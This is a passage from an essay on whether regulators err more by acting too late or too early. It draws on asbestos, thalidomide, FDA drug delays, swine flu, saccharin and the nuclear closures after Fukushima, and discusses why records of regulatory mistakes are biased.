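The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) is the best-known record of governments acting too late. Its 14 case studies include asbestos, overfishing, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and mad cow disease. In each, someone had given a warning well before governments took effective action. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

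The report cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in building work and compensation. In 1965, the link between asbestos and a rare cancer was plausible but unproven. The estimate covers only one country and one material.

The editors also looked for false alarms and asked industry representatives to suggest some, but received none they thought strong enough to include. Critics of precaution nevertheless believed there were many. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner therefore collected 88 cases that people had described as regulatory false alarms, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), and concluded that few were genuine. In a chapter of the agency's second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner put the number at four: swine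 flu, saccharin, food irradiation and an expected return of a maize disease.

In 1976, the year of the Cambridge moratorium, swine flu broke out at an army base in New Jersey, and the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it, and some of those patients died. In 1977, the FDA proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin because rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the tumours came from a process specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

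A count of four in 88 doesn't mean that governments were right in the other 84 cases. Hansen and his colleagues sorted those cases into several groups, including real hazards, questions that scientists had not settled, alarms that never led to a rule, and cases in which avoiding one risk created another. Only the first group clearly supports the regulators. An unsettled case may turn out to be a false alarm, and a rule can address a real hazard and still cost far more than it saves. Such a rule is a mistake by the test of expected cost, but the count would not include it.

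### When caution was the costly choice

Drug regulation has produced both kinds of mistake. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

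The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law cut the number of new drugs from about 40 a year to about 16, without a matching fall in the share that were ineffective. Other economists later found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where no such law applied, though the decline was smaller, so the American rules probably caused only part of the fall.

Delays can also kill people. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that a heart drug called practolol, already on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. If so, a delay of a few years killed more people than most of the disasters in *Late Lessons*. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975. Related drugs turned out to reduce deaths after heart attacks, so the delay did harm even though practolol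 itself was a poor drug.

Conventional drug trials allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm from approving useless drugs against the harm from withholding good ones. They found that the best limit was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and about 1% for prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly. By their estimates, a single standard is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, the same pattern that Tan and Basten's players showed.

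Limits on nuclear power are the other well-known example. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed about half of its reactors within months. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that policymakers could judge the closures worthwhile only by greatly overestimating the risk or cost of an accident.

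Japan closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that about 1,280 people died in large Japanese cities between 2011 and 2014 because they heated their homes less. It estimates that the accident itself killed fewer people.

These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The German study relies on a prediction of which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Reactors may also have a good safety record partly because regulators were strict, in which case the record doesn't show how safe they would be under looser rules. Still, the closures are hard to defend on expected cost unless the chance of a serious accident was much higher than the industry's history suggests. They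 are also the sort of mistake that Hansen's count leaves out, because the danger of radiation is real.

### What the record leaves out

Collections of past mistakes are a poor guide to whether people and governments err more often by acting or by not acting, because some mistakes are much easier to find than others. People who fall ill from a dangerous drug can be identified, and they have doctors and sometimes lawyers to document the harm. People who die because a drug was late usually don't know that it could have saved them. In 1974 the head of the FDA, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. This gives officials who want to avoid blame a reason to delay approval.

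Whether the harm from acting or from not acting is more visible depends on how quickly the damage appears, whether people can trace it to a cause, and whether the victims are organised. In the 1980s people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, and in October 1988 they protested outside the FDA's headquarters. The agency later sped up approvals for life-threatening diseases. Harm from a missing rule can also be hard to see. Lung cancer from asbestos looks like lung cancer from smoking and appears decades after the exposure, whereas a company that has to close a factory because of a new rule will make sure the government hears about it.

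A successful rule is also easy to mistake for a false alarm. If a government requires secure laboratories and no epidemic follows, the rule may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. The record of safe research in Cambridge fits both explanations because biologists there worked under containment rules throughout.

Even a complete list of outcomes would not settle the question, because good decisions can turn out badly. Suppose a government faces a hundred separate hazards, each with a 5% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, and adopts the $2 billion rule against every one. The rules cost $200 billion and prevent 80% of the $500 billion in expected losses, for an expected net saving of $200 billion. Yet about 95 of the disasters would not have happened even without the rules. If regulators were choosing well in such cases, most of their rules would look like false alarms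 afterwards, and a record with hardly any false alarms would suggest that they wait too long. But Hansen's 88 cases can't establish that regulators wait too long, because critics of regulation picked them as examples instead of drawing them at random from all rules.

Books of late lessons have the opposite problem, because they begin with known disasters and look back for warnings, which they will nearly always find. To judge whether a government should have listened, we also need to know how many equally credible warnings came to nothing. Even if a government was right to ignore a hundred hazards that each had a 1% chance of disaster, at least one would probably still end in disaster, and a book could then make a convincing case that ignoring it was a mistake.

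Comparisons between places avoid some of these difficulties because they start from a difference in policy rather than a famous mistake. When one country approves a drug years before another, researchers can count the patients it helped and harmed in the meantime. They have done this much more for medicines than for most other hazards, largely because drug regulators record what they refuse as well as what they allow. An agency that never writes a rule usually leaves no such record, so researchers have to establish that it had a choice before they can measure the harm from its inaction.
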